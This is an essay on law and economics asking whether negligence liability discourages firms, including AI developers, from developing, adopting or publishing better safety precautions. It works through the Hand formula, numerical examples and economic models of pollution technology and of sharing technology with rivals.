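# Does negligence law discourage firms from developing and sharing better safety measures? The argument, the evidence and the case of AI developers

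## How a better precaution raises the standard of care

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them and collect money for the loss. In the United States and other countries whose law descends from England's, many accident claims against firms are for negligence, which means the injured person must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends partly on which precautions are possible. Nobody could fault a shipowner for sailing without a radio before radios existed. Once a better precaution exists, a court may conclude that a careful firm would have used it, and firms that want to count as careful must then pay for it.

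Economists and legal scholars have asked whether this gives firms a reason not to invent, use or publish better precautions. The question now matters for AI developers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern the most advanced AI development as long as regulation that applies before harm occurs stays weak. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for liability, but warns that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems.

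### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a firm pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for harm it caused however careful it was. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) identifies two main conditions that American courts attach to strict liability. The activity must stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Courts interpret "common" so broadly that cranes, airlines, water utilities and petroleum storage generally fall under negligence. The rules for defective products are often called strict liability, but a plaintiff who challenges a product's design commonly has to point to a safer feasible one, so the question of what was possible comes up again.

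The standard of care is the level of precaution a firm must take to avoid being found negligent. Its best-known formulation comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which considered whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving the *Anna C* unattended. In January 1944 the barge broke loose from a New York pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and sank. Its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke away. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone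 aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether custom should settle the matter at night.

Precautions seldom remove a risk altogether, so Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, takes P to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury. P times L is then the fall in expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. (A 3% chance of a $100,000 loss is an expected harm of $3,000.) In one of Shavell's examples, a blasting firm can spend $1,000 on a safety barrier that cuts expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000. The barrier saves more than it costs, so a court that applies the formula would require it. The court would not require a second $1,000 barrier that cut expected harm by only another $500.

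The firm that builds the first barrier spends $1,000 and owes nothing for the remaining $15,000 of expected harm. Weil calls what is left "reasonable risks" and objects that careful firms may offload them onto other people without compensation. *Liability Rules in Principle*, a primer on the economics of tort, describes due care as a "safe harbor" and explains that a manufacturer whose defect rate is low enough to escape liability has no incentive to count the remaining injuries when it decides how much to produce.

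Courts rarely have numbers to put into the formula. Weil accepts that quantifying its three terms looks infeasible in most cases, but adds that many lawyers and judges still regard a loose approximation of it as the ideal. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, likewise describes the negligence inquiry as weighing costs against benefits. The argument about innovation depends only on the loose version, in which a new precaution tends to become obligatory if its burden is clearly small relative to the harm it prevents.

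### What a new precaution costs a careful firm

The argument runs in four steps.

1. Someone develops a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so it passes the Hand formula.
2. Injured people point to the precaution in lawsuits, and courts come to treat its absence as negligence. They need not wait for the whole industry to adopt it: *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*, for the rule that courts look to reasonable practice rather than common practice.
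3. A careful firm now pays for the precaution. It saves nothing on accidents in return, since it was not paying for those accidents before.
4. The firm's managers can foresee all this when they decide whether to fund the research.

The standard-raising effect is the rise in what courts require, and a firm's compliance cost is what it spends to keep up with the standard.

Suppose an activity carries a 3% chance each year of a $100 million loss, and no known precaution is worth its cost. Expected harm is $3 million a year. Under negligence, the firm pays none of it, because it did not omit any precaution it should have taken, and the victims bear the loss. Now suppose a new precaution becomes available that costs $1 million a year and cuts the probability to 1%. Expected harm falls by $2 million a year, so society gains $1 million a year after the cost of the precaution. A strictly liable firm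 gains the same amount, because its expected annual costs fall from $3 million in damages to $1 million in damages plus $1 million for the precaution.

Under negligence, the careful firm goes from paying nothing to paying $1 million a year for the precaution. If it refused, it would be negligent and would face expected damages of $3 million a year, or $2 million if courts charged it only for the accidents that the precaution would have prevented. Complying costs less in either case, so the firm complies. The victims are then $2 million a year better off, and the firm is $1 million a year worse off, even if the research was free. A strictly liable firm would pay several million dollars for the research, because the savings would repay it within a few years, while the firm under negligence would pay as much as $1 million a year to prevent the discovery.

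By contrast, negligence does not discourage research that makes an existing precaution cheaper. Suppose that, for the same risk, a precaution that cuts the probability from 3% to 1% already exists and costs $1.5 million a year. It prevents $2 million of expected harm, so courts already require it and careful firms pay for it. An innovation that gives the same protection for $0.5 million a year saves a careful firm $1 million a year under either negligence or strict liability, which equals the saving to society.

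Let C be the yearly cost of the precautions courts require and H the expected harm that remains once firms have taken them. Society bears C + H, as does a strictly liable firm, but a careful firm under negligence bears only C. An innovation that changes these amounts by ΔC and ΔH is therefore worth −(ΔC + ΔH) to society and −ΔC to the careful firm. The difference is −ΔH, the reduction in expected harm, from which the careful firm gains nothing.

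The distinction between risk-reducing and cost-reducing innovation is less clear than the two examples suggest. Suppose the old precaution had cost $2.5 million. It would have failed the Hand formula, so no court would have required it. An innovation that cuts the cost to $1.5 million would make the precaution pass, and a careful firm would then have to spend $1.5 million that it didn't have to spend before. Other innovations make a required precaution both cheaper and more protective. The firm gains from these, but less than society does, so it may invest too little in them even though it has no wish to see them fail. Jacob (2015), in *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law*, calls innovations that change both the cost of care and the level of risk "double-impact". The table compares the four cases, in millions of dollars a year.

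| Innovation | Careful firm under negligence pays | Strictly liable firm pays (equal to society's cost) |
|---|---|---|
| New $1m precaution cuts the probability from 3% to 1% | 0, then 1.0 | 3.0, then 2.0 |
| Precaution already required falls from $1.5m to $0.5m | 1.5, then 0.5 | 2.5, then 1.5 |
| Precaution not yet required falls from $2.5m to $1.5m | 0, then 1.5 | 3.0, then 2.5 |
| Required precaution falls from $1.5m to $1.2m and cuts the probability to 0.5% instead of 1% | 1.5, then 1.2 | 2.5, then 1.7 |

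A reluctant innovator escapes the formula's duty by never learning of a cheap way to prevent harm, but a firm can also escape it by keeping the harm smaller than the cost of prevention. Weil reproduces an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel in which a factory can stop its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, which is too little to justify the smokestack. At high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm, which is enough. The factory does better to stay small and keep its $1,000 than to expand, raise the smokestack and keep $980, even though expansion would leave the factory and its neighbours $90 better off in total.

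### Where the argument needs help

The $1 million loss rests on several assumptions, and it shrinks or disappears when they fail.

The argument that negligence law discourages innovation depends on the standard of care rising when technology improves. If a regulator announces a standard in advance and leaves it unchanged, a careful firm doesn't have to buy the new precaution, so it has no reason to fear the invention or to pay for it. Economists who model the problem look closely at whether the standard changes. In Endres and Friehe (2011), *The Monopolistic Polluter under Environmental Liability Law*, for instance, a firm that obeys the negligence standard cares mainly about how innovation might shift that standard.

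Courts also have to know about a precaution before it can raise the standard of care. Shavell's examples of care that negligence law cannot cover include a new test that a blasting firm could have used to predict dangers but that the court has never heard of. A firm can therefore research better precautions without raising the standard, as long as it keeps the results secret. This weakens the case that negligence law discourages research but strengthens the case that it encourages secrecy.

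The argument also assumes that careful firms never pay damages. In practice courts make mistakes, and a firm that expects to lose some suits despite taking due care benefits from having fewer accidents. Suppose it expects to pay for one accident in five. Before the new precaution, its expected damages are $0.6 million a year. Afterwards it pays $1 million for the precaution and $0.2 million in damages, so it is $0.6 million worse off, compared with $1 million if courts made no mistakes. Errors therefore reduce the firm's loss from the invention, but on these numbers it would have to expect to pay for half of all accidents, despite due care, before the invention left it no worse off.

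The argument is strongest for harm to strangers, or for dangers that buyers cannot judge. When the potential victims are the firm's own customers and can see how safe the product is, they will pay more for a safer one, so the firm recovers some of the benefit through its prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews the economics of product accidents, reports that care falls further below the efficient level the less consumers can see of a product's safety.

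Finally, the firm's restraint has to keep the standard of care from rising. If a rival, a supplier or a university laboratory is about to find the same precaution, the standard will rise anyway, and the firm will only have delayed it.

### Developing, adopting and publishing

People who say that negligence law "discourages safety innovation" may mean that firms develop too few precautions, that they don't use the ones they know about, or that they don't share them. A firm that invents a precaution and uses it everywhere but tells nobody would fit only the third claim. Each claim also needs different evidence.

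The worked example most directly supports the claim about development, but the effect is hard to observe because research that nobody funded leaves no record. The natural evidence is statistical comparisons of research spending, patents or new products across places or periods with different liability rules. If the argument is right, negligence should reduce innovations that add to what courts require but not those that only make required precautions cheaper, so studies that combine the two may find very little effect. Studies may also mislead if they measure how much liability firms face but ignore the rule behind it, since heavier strict liability should encourage the research that a rising negligence standard discourages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the empirical findings as mixed: liability's effect on incentives to innovate changes direction as liability grows,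 and more liability sometimes does little or nothing for product safety.

Once courts know of the $1 million precaution, however, negligence gives a firm a strong reason to adopt it, because going without it means $2 million or $3 million in expected damages. If the negligence standard is to deter a firm from using a worthwhile precaution, its managers must believe something more. They may think that no plaintiff will be able to prove the need for it, as in Shavell's example of a construction company that keeps an old crane because evidence of a clear need for a newer one would be difficult to produce. Or they may fear that fitting the precaution to one product will show that they could have fitted it to all the others. The relevant evidence is internal memoranda, testimony and trial records that show a working precaution, its cost, and the reasons managers gave for not using it.

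The reasons matter because a different feature of tort law can also lead someone to shelve an invention. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts rely too much on custom, meaning what firms or professionals in a field usually do. They imagine a doctor who invents a way of stabilising injured patients that causes permanent damage in 2% of cases, where the customary method causes it in 5%. Doctors who follow custom will probably win their lawsuits, while those who use the better method may have to pay every time it fails. The innovator in this example suffers because the standard of care stays the same, which is the opposite of the standard-raising effect. One of the two remedies that Parchomovsky and Stein propose is to drop custom and judge conduct by costs and benefits alone. That would protect the doctor, but it would also make the standard respond faster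 to new precautions and so strengthen the effect in the $1 million example. A shelved invention is therefore evidence for the standard-raising effect only if the record shows that it was shelved for fear of raising the standard, rather than for fear of departing from custom.

The claim that negligence law discourages firms from publishing safety measures has to be tested against what firms release, license, patent or keep secret, and what happens to their rivals afterwards. Firms also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so secrecy alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a firm withholding a precaution that has no competitive value, or lawyers advising against publishing it. For AI developers, the concern extends to safety commitments. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that companies which publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards strengthen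 the case that those standards are reasonable care. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a company to promise less.

Ramakrishnan's warning about developers who avoid investigating risks is similar to this worry, but it concerns P and L rather than B. Finding a new hazard shows a developer that P or L is larger than it had assumed, whereas finding a new safeguard shows that B is smaller. Either discovery can create a duty where there was none, and a developer that publishes a test for dangerous behaviour together with a method for correcting it may make both discoveries at once.

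## Economic models of investment in better precautions

A firm either had the $1 million precaution or lacked it, but most precautions come in degrees. A factory can filter more or less of its smoke, and research can make each further unit of filtering cheaper. Under negligence, such an improvement cuts the cost of the filtering a careful firm already does, but it also makes further filtering worth requiring. Economists have built models to find out which effect is larger.

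### A monopolist that pollutes

Endres and Friehe model a monopolist whose production pollutes. The firm can clean up x units of pollution at the end of the process, for instance with a scrubber, at a cost g(x, a), where a is the level of the cleaning technology. A higher a lowers both the total cost of cleaning and the cost of cleaning each additional unit. The remaining pollution causes harm D, and each further unit does more harm than the one before. In the earlier notation, g corresponds to C and D to H.

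The firm first decides how much to spend on raising a, and only then how much to produce and clean up. Under negligence, a policymaker looks at the existing technology and sets the standard of care at the x that minimises g + D, which is Endres and Friehe's reading of the Hand formula. At that level, the last unit of cleaning costs as much as the harm it prevents. Research that makes further cleaning cheaper therefore raises the standard. A standard set after the available technology is known is a responsive standard.

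As in section 1, a firm that meets the standard pays only g, while a strictly liable firm pays g + D. For any given output, the strictly liable firm therefore chooses the same x that the standard would require.

The two rules part ways over research. When a rises slightly, a strictly liable firm saves money on the cleaning it already does. It also decides to clean up a little more, but this hardly changes its total bill, because the last unit of cleaning costs as much as it saves in damages. A compliant firm under negligence makes the same saving on its existing cleaning. It then has to pay for the extra cleaning that the higher standard demands, and it was never going to pay the damages that the extra cleaning prevents. Its compliance cost changes by

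∂g/∂a + (∂g/∂x)(dx/da)

for each unit increase in a. The first term is negative and is the saving. The second is positive, and Endres and Friehe call it the "strategic effect". It is the standard-raising effect expressed as a cost to the firm.

In their Proposition 4, Endres and Friehe show that, for given levels of output and cleaning, a firm under negligence invests less in cleaning technology than would be best for society, and that the shortfall grows with the strategic effect. The proposition also covers what they call integrated technology, a change in the production process that creates less pollution to begin with. Because less then remains to be cleaned up, the standard falls, and a firm under negligence invests in integrated technology only for that reason. The firm again invests too little, because it saves the cost of the cleaning it no longer has to do but gains nothing from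 preventing pollution that it would have been allowed to leave.

Strict liability does not produce ideal results in this model either. A monopolist already produces too little in order to keep its price up, and having to pay for harm makes it produce even less. Endres and Friehe find that, for this reason, negligence is often better for society when technology is held constant. Research can reverse that ranking, but they do not show that it always does. They find that the firm does less research under negligence if its output and amount of cleaning are the same under both rules. But the firm produces and cleans up more under negligence, and the more it cleans up, the more it gains from reducing the cost of cleaning.

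### When an improvement costs the firm money

A simple case shows how large the strategic effect can be. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Endres and Friehe. Hold output constant, let the firm give off 10 units of pollution, and suppose that

g = x²/(2a) and D = (10 − x)²/2.

One more unit of cleaning then costs x/a and prevents 10 − x of harm. The standard is the level at which these are equal, x = 10a/(1 + a). At that level, the compliance cost is 50a/(1 + a)² and the total cost to society is 50/(1 + a).

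| Technology (a) | Standard (x) | Compliance cost (g) | Remaining harm (D) | Total social cost (g + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Going from 0.5 to 1 saves society 8.3 but raises the careful firm's costs by 1.4, even if the research was free. Going from 1 to 2 saves society another 8.3 and lowers the firm's costs by 1.4, back to their level at 0.5. A firm that began at 0.5 is therefore better off only past 2.

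Compliance cost peaks at a = 1. Above that level, small improvements save the firm money, and its share of their value to society is (a − 1)/(a + 1), or a third at a = 2 and three fifths at a = 4. The firm gains because good technology already lets it clean up most of its pollution, so the standard can't rise much further. The firm whose $1.5 million precaution became cheaper was in a similar position. When a is close to zero, cleaning is so expensive that the standard requires almost none of it. The firm then pays almost nothing, so no discovery could leave it noticeably better off. The $1 million precaution had the same problem. The turning point depends on the formulas, so the number 1 has no special significance.

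Suppose that research costs 1, in the same units as the table, for each unit increase in a, and that the firm starts at 0.5. A strictly liable firm would raise a to about 6.1, which is also the best level for society. Society's total cost, including research, would fall from 33.3 to 12.6. Under negligence, the most profitable research programme would raise a to about 4.7, and the firm would pay 11.4 for research and compliance together. It would pay 11.1 if it did no research, so it does none.

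A small change in the cost of research can move the firm from doing none to doing most of what it should. If research were a tenth cheaper, the firm would raise a from zero to about 5.1, roughly three quarters of the research that society would want at that price. In Proposition 4 of Endres and Friehe's paper, the firm invests at least something in cleaning technology, but the paper's conclusion allows that the firm may have no incentive to invest. The illustration supports the conclusion, since zero can be the firm's best choice even when research would be very valuable.

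### Setting the standard in advance

These results all depend on the standard changing after the firm has done its research, as Endres and Friehe acknowledge. They defend this assumption by arguing that policymakers may be unable to commit to a standard, or may not know what technology could achieve. The alternative is a fixed standard, which a regulator announces in advance and leaves unchanged when technology improves.

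Jacob (2011), in the doctoral thesis *Règles de responsabilité optimales face aux risques et choix technologiques des firmes*, describes a model from Endres and Bertram's (2006) *The development of care technology under liability law*. In the model, a firm operates for two periods and can spend money in the first to make care cheaper in the second. It can always pay damages in full, and its potential victims have no dealings with it. If the regulator knows what research could achieve and commits to the ideal standard, negligence and strict liability both lead the firm to take the ideal care and do the ideal amount of research. If the regulator can see only the technology the firm actually uses, it has to set the standard after the research. The firm foresees this and invests too little.

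In the illustration, the ideal amount of cleaning once research is possible is about 8.6 units. If the regulator announces that standard at the outset, the firm must clean up 8.6 units whatever it discovers, so it keeps all the savings from its discoveries. The table shows what the firm does under this and other rules, with research costs included.

| Rule | Technology chosen (a) | Units cleaned up (x) | Firm's cost | Society's cost |
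|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 6.1 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Negligence, responsive standard | 0.5 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Negligence, standard fixed at 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| Negligence, standard fixed at 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 26.4 |
| Negligence, standard fixed at 9.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 12.7 |

However, a regulator has to know where research will lead before anyone has done it. A regulator that knew only the existing technology would fix the standard at 3.3. The firm would still do more research than under the responsive standard, because it would keep what it saved. But it would clean up no more than before, so the victims would gain nothing.

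Endres and Bertram also considered regulators who misjudge what research can achieve. If the regulator underestimates it, the standard is too low and the firm takes too little care and does too little research, while overestimating it leads to too much of both if the firm complies. But when the standard is high enough (above about 9.3 in the illustration), the firm does better to ignore it and pay for all the harm it causes, and so behaves exactly as it would under strict liability.

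According to Jacob's thesis, Zerbe made a similar point in environmental economics in 1970, comparing a fixed limit on emissions with a tax on each unit emitted. Under either policy, a firm gains from finding a cheaper way to cut emissions by the amount the limit requires, but under the tax it also gains from cutting them further. Strict liability resembles the tax because the firm pays for each additional unit of harm.

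Real standards fall somewhere between the two. Endres and Friehe based their standard partly on German environmental law, under which a polluter can escape a presumption that it caused the harm by showing that it complied with clean-air rules. An agency writes such rules in advance but can revise them later, and how quickly it does so matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to fund research. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law* (Endres and Friehe, 2012) uses a separate model of two competing firms and finds that the incentive to invest under negligence depends on when the policymaker acts, whether each firm has its own standard, and whether precautions are durable.

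### Cheaper care and lower risk

Research in Endres and Bertram's model can only make care cheaper. Jacob's thesis also allows research to reduce the probability of an accident at any given level of care. Including these "double-impact" innovations reveals a weakness that fixing the standard does not remove.

An innovation that reduces the probability of an accident without changing the cost of care benefits a strictly liable firm. Under negligence, a careful firm gains nothing from it if the standard is fixed, and may lose if the standard is responsive. Jacob assumes that better technology also makes additional care more effective. The ideal level of care then rises, and the firm has to spend more to reach it.

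That assumption does not fit every innovation. Endres and Friehe's cleaner production process reduces harm and lowers the standard of care, because it leaves less pollution for a scrubber to remove. A fire-resistant building material that made night patrols unnecessary would have the same effect. A careful firm therefore has reason to fear safety innovations that add to the precautions a court would require, but some reason to welcome those that replace them.

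Jacob then compares two sorts of regulator. A "conformist" regulator, or follower, sets the level of care that is best for the technology a firm already has. A "proactive" regulator, or leader, also considers how the standard will affect research. The thesis finds that strict liability is always preferable with a conformist regulator, but that negligence can be better with a proactive one if the innovation mainly reduces the cost of care. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law*, Jacob's 2011 working paper, reports the same ranking. However, the summary of Jacob's 2015 article on double-impact innovations describes negligence as "dominated by strict liability", with no exception for proactive regulators.

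The most likely explanation is that the earlier work includes a second firm. In the thesis, one firm does the research and can sell a licence to another, which cannot invent but can imitate imperfectly. The threat of imitation limits what the inventor can charge, so even a strictly liable inventor captures only part of the value of its discovery and does too little research. Jacob shows that strict liability would produce the ideal amount of research if imitation were impossible. Imitation therefore creates a shortfall for a proactive regulator to correct. The regulator presumably does this by announcing a demanding standard in advance, which makes cheaper care more valuable to the inventor. This would not work for innovations that only reduce the probability of an accident, since a firm that complies with the standard gains nothing from them.

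The later article's title omits the word "diffusion", and its summary mentions no second firm. If the later model has no imitator, strict liability no longer falls short, and negligence can at best match it. The two rankings would then apply to different situations, so they would not contradict each other.

They do agree about regulators who follow. A court that first learns of a precaution after an accident, and then asks what care was reasonable given that precaution, is closer to Jacob's conformist than to his leader. An agency that publishes technical requirements years ahead might be a leader. So Jacob's earlier work favours a negligence rule in circumstances rather unlike an ordinary lawsuit.

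Negligence does better in another model. In *It's All in the Mix!*, Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014) study firms that have different research costs and learn from one another's results. The government subsidises research but cannot observe each firm's costs. The best rule is usually "double negligence", under which a firm must meet both an emissions limit and a minimum level of technology to escape liability. Under conditions they describe as modest, ordinary negligence comes second and strict liability third. Double negligence can make a firm liable for neglecting research, whereas the standard in the monopolist model treats a firm as careful even if it never improves its scrubber.

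### Choosing the wrong innovation

Endres and Friehe (2013), in *Led on the Wrong Track*, show that negligence can affect which research a firm chooses as well as how much it does. In their model, a polluter under negligence may prefer a technical change that is worse for society than another it could have made. Under strict liability, it chooses the better one.

Extending the earlier illustration produces such a choice, though the numbers are again not theirs. Suppose that a is 1 and the firm can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same. The first would improve the scrubber and raise a to 2. The second would change the production process so that the firm emits 9 units of pollution instead of 10.

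| Project | Saving to society | Saving to a careful firm under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Better scrubber (a rises from 1 to 2) | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Cleaner process (pollution falls from 10 to 9) | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The better scrubber is worth far more to society than the cleaner process, but it raises the standard from 5 units to 6.7, and paying for the extra cleaning uses up most of what the firm saves. The cleaner process lowers the standard to 4.5. A firm that meets the standard therefore chooses the cleaner process, while a strictly liable firm chooses the scrubber because its savings equal society's.

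A researcher who looked only at the firm's patent count or research budget would miss this, because the firm carries out one project under either rule.

### Mistaken courts, attentive customers and empty pockets

Like the argument in section 1, the monopolist model assumes that courts make no mistakes. The earlier firm that expected to pay for one accident in five fits into the same formulas. If a careful firm expects to bear a share s of the remaining harm, its cost is g + sD, and the level of technology above which improvements start to pay falls from 1 to 1 − 2s. With s at one fifth, it falls to 0.6. With s at one half, every improvement pays, whatever the starting point. (This is an odd argument for inaccurate courts, and careful firms would not thank anyone for making it.)

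The same calculation applies when customers will pay more for a safer product. In Endres and Friehe's model, the price buyers pay depends only on how much the firm produces, and the victims in Endres and Bertram's model are strangers. A firm that recovered half the value of reduced harm through its prices would be in the same position as one that expected to pay for half of all accidents, and would have no reason to fear a better precaution.

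Some models include customers. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models people who choose between driving themselves and buying a driverless car whose manufacturer can invest in making it safer. Strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient research than negligence does, and more people adopt the cars. But these buyers choose the car partly to shift liability onto the manufacturer rather than to be safer, so the result doesn't show how negligence would perform if buyers paid for safety in full.

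The assumption that most favors strict liability is that firms pay for all the harm they cause. Some victims never sue, and a firm that causes a disaster may not have enough money to pay for it. A strictly liable firm that expects to pay for only half of the harm it causes will take too little care. At a = 1, it cleans up 3.3 units instead of the ideal 5. A firm under negligence still cleans up 5, because meeting the standard costs it 12.5 and ignoring the standard would cost 16.7, even with half the damages unpaid. The firm still meets the standard despite a fair amount of underpayment because even a small lapse in care would make it liable for all the remaining harm.

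At that same level of technology, strict liability still gives the firm more reason to do research, because the firm captures 44% of the value of a small improvement under strict liability and nothing under negligence. In this example, unpaid damages therefore give society a reason to prefer negligence for the care firms take today, but not for the technology they develop. If the firm expected to pay less than a third of the harm, it would disregard the standard at a = 1, and the two rules would have the same effect on both care and research. *Preventing Technological Risks with the Civil Liability System* combines insolvency with double-impact innovation and also finds that how well negligence performs depends on the type of innovation and on how the regulator behaves.

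The models also assume that the firm uses whatever it develops and that the regulator sees it. Endres and Bertram's less informed regulator sees only the technology in use, so a firm could leave a discovery unused and still be held to the old standard. In a model with one firm and one technology, its only gain would be avoiding the higher compliance cost, which it could have done more cheaply by not doing the research. Leaving a discovery unused makes sense for a firm that finds a better precaution while looking for something else, or that wants it in reserve in case a rival finds it too. A firm with rivals may also be able to profit from a higher standard, a possibility that *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) examines separately.

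## Economic models of sharing a precaution with rivals

A firm that shares a better precaution with its rivals may change what courts demand of them, and sometimes of the firm itself. Endres and Friehe examine whether a polluter with advanced cleaning technology gains by sharing it with other polluters. They find that if the technology makes every further unit of cleaning cheaper, the incentive to share is right for society under strict liability but too weak under negligence.

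### How sharing moves the standard

The scrubber illustration from section 2 shows one way this can happen. The numbers again do not come from Endres and Friehe. Suppose two firms each give off 10 units of pollution and harm different neighbours. The innovator's technology is at a = 2 and its rival's is at a = 1. Sharing costs nothing and brings the rival up to 2. The table gives each firm's costs before and after sharing.

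| Rule | Innovator's cost | Rival's cost | Saving to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 16.7, then 16.7 | 25.0, then 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Negligence, separate standard for each firm | 11.1, then 11.1 | 12.5, then 11.1 | 8.3 |
| Negligence, one standard for both firms | 8.2, then 11.1 | 16.3, then 11.1 | 9.5 |

Under strict liability, the innovator loses nothing by sharing and could sell the technology for as much as 8.3, the full saving to society. When negligence law sets a separate standard for each firm, the innovator still loses nothing, but the rival would pay only 1.4 because most of the benefit goes to the rival's neighbours.

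When both firms must meet the same standard, the innovator has a reason not to share its better cleaning technology. The standard that minimises the firms' combined costs is initially 5.7 units, which is low because cleaning is expensive for the rival. Once the rival has the technology, the standard rises to 6.7, and the innovator has to clean up more too. Sharing costs the innovator 2.9, so it won't give the technology away. It might still sell it, since the rival saves 5.2, which is more than the innovator loses.

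A rival may not want the technology. A rival at a = 0.5 with its own standard would refuse a technology of 1 even for free, because its compliance cost would rise from 11.1 to 12.5. Endres and Rundshagen (2012), in *Incentives to Diffuse Advanced Abatement Technology*, allow for such refusals in a model of emission taxes and quotas. The innovator chooses how much technology to release, the rival chooses how much to adopt, and the smaller of the two amounts spreads. Governments then reset their policy.

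Under strict liability, an innovator has a reason to share if both firms pollute the same water and each further unit of pollution does more harm than the one before. Sharing helps the rival pollute less, which makes the innovator's remaining pollution less harmful. Endres and Rundshagen describe a similar effect with a national emissions tax: as better technology spreads, the last unit of pollution does less harm, so the government lowers the tax and both firms pay less.

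When two firms cause one loss, the law has to divide the liability between them. Li (2014), in *Market competition and abatement technology diffusion under environmental liability law*, studies firms that also compete for customers. The paper finds that an equal split cannot induce the owner of a technology to share it, but a split that puts more than half of the liability on the owner can. Presumably, an owner with the larger share gains enough from reducing the loss to make up for helping a competitor. 宋 (2014), in *Incentives for Firms to Share Abatement Technology under a Proportional Liability Rule*, finds an efficient outcome only when harm rises in step with pollution and sharing is free. More generally, according to Endres and colleagues, strict liability fails to produce the right amount of pollution when several firms cause the same harm, whereas negligence can succeed.

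### When negligence encourages more sharing

Endres and Friehe reach a different result for technologies that make the first cuts in emissions cheaper but the last cuts more expensive. They find that negligence may then give better incentives to share than strict liability. A more efficient coal-fired power station may be an example, because it makes modest cuts in emissions cheap, but replacing it with wind turbines then costs more for each tonne avoided.

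The likely reason is that sharing the technology can lower the common standard, which saves money for both the innovator and its rival. This happens when the standard lies in the range where the technology makes further cleaning more expensive. Under strict liability, the innovator gets no such saving. If the firms pollute the same water, sharing may even leave the innovator worse off, because the rival then cleans up less and the innovator's own pollution does more harm.

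Knowledge can also leak to other firms whether or not the innovator wants it to. *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) finds that such leaks distort the incentive to innovate under both strict liability and negligence, but less under negligence if the standard of care is close enough to the best level achievable given the leaks.

In the later model by Endres and colleagues, each firm's technology equals its own research plus a fraction α of the other firm's. A strictly liable firm weighs the cost of research against its own savings and ignores the other firm's gain, so it does too little research. A subsidy equal to that gain would correct this. Negligence law includes no such subsidy, but a demanding standard can make up part of the shortfall, as it seems to do in Jacob's model.

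In the scrubber illustration, that advantage is small. Suppose half of each firm's research reaches the other, and research costs the same as before. The ideal level of technology rises from 6.1 to 7.7, because each firm's research now helps two firms. Strictly liable firms reach only 6.1, while firms under the best fixed negligence standard, about 8.8 units of cleaning, reach 6.2.

### Two firms and the $1 million precaution

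None of these models accounts for what a court knows. The precaution in the earlier example costs $1 million a year and prevents $2 million of expected harm. In this case, two firms carry on the same activity, neither currently pays anything, and one discovers the precaution.

Suppose courts expect firms to take only publicly known precautions. If the innovator says nothing, both firms continue to pay nothing. If it publishes, each firm must spend $1 million a year, and the victims gain $4 million in total. Secrecy therefore saves the innovator and its unaware rival $1 million a year each, but costs society a net $2 million.

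Now suppose courts also count what the innovator itself knows (see section 4). The innovator must then use the precaution whether or not it publishes. If it keeps quiet, it pays $1 million and its rival pays nothing. If it publishes, it still pays $1 million, but the rival must pay too. A firm that competes with the rival may care a great deal about raising the rival's costs, while a firm that doesn't compete has little reason to publish or to keep quiet.

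If courts count a firm's private knowledge, a firm that has discovered a precaution no longer saves money by keeping it secret. But a firm can still avoid the cost of the precaution by never looking for it, so the rule can discourage research as well as encourage publication. It also gives a firm that has made the discovery a reason to hide the evidence from plaintiffs.

### Licensing a precaution that courts require

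A patent gives the innovator another way to profit. Suppose the innovator charges the rival a royalty of $0.5 million a year. The rival then pays $1.5 million for a precaution that prevents $2 million of expected harm. The precaution still passes the Hand formula, so the rival has to buy it, and the innovator's net cost falls from $1 million to $0.5 million.

The innovator earns more when it has more rivals. At a royalty of $0.5 million a year, it breaks even with two rivals and makes $0.5 million a year with three. In general, if n rivals each pay R million dollars a year, it makes nR − 1 million dollars a year. The royalty must stay below $1 million, because otherwise the precaution would cost at least as much as the harm it prevents and courts would stop requiring it. At a royalty just under $1 million, an innovator with ten rivals makes almost $9 million a year, out of the $11 million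 that society gains when all eleven firms use the precaution.

If courts count only public knowledge, licensing beats secrecy only when total royalties, nR, exceed the innovator's own compliance cost of 1. An innovator with a single rival would still keep the precaution secret, since even the highest royalty would fall just short of that cost. The standard-raising effect is therefore strongest in industries with few firms.

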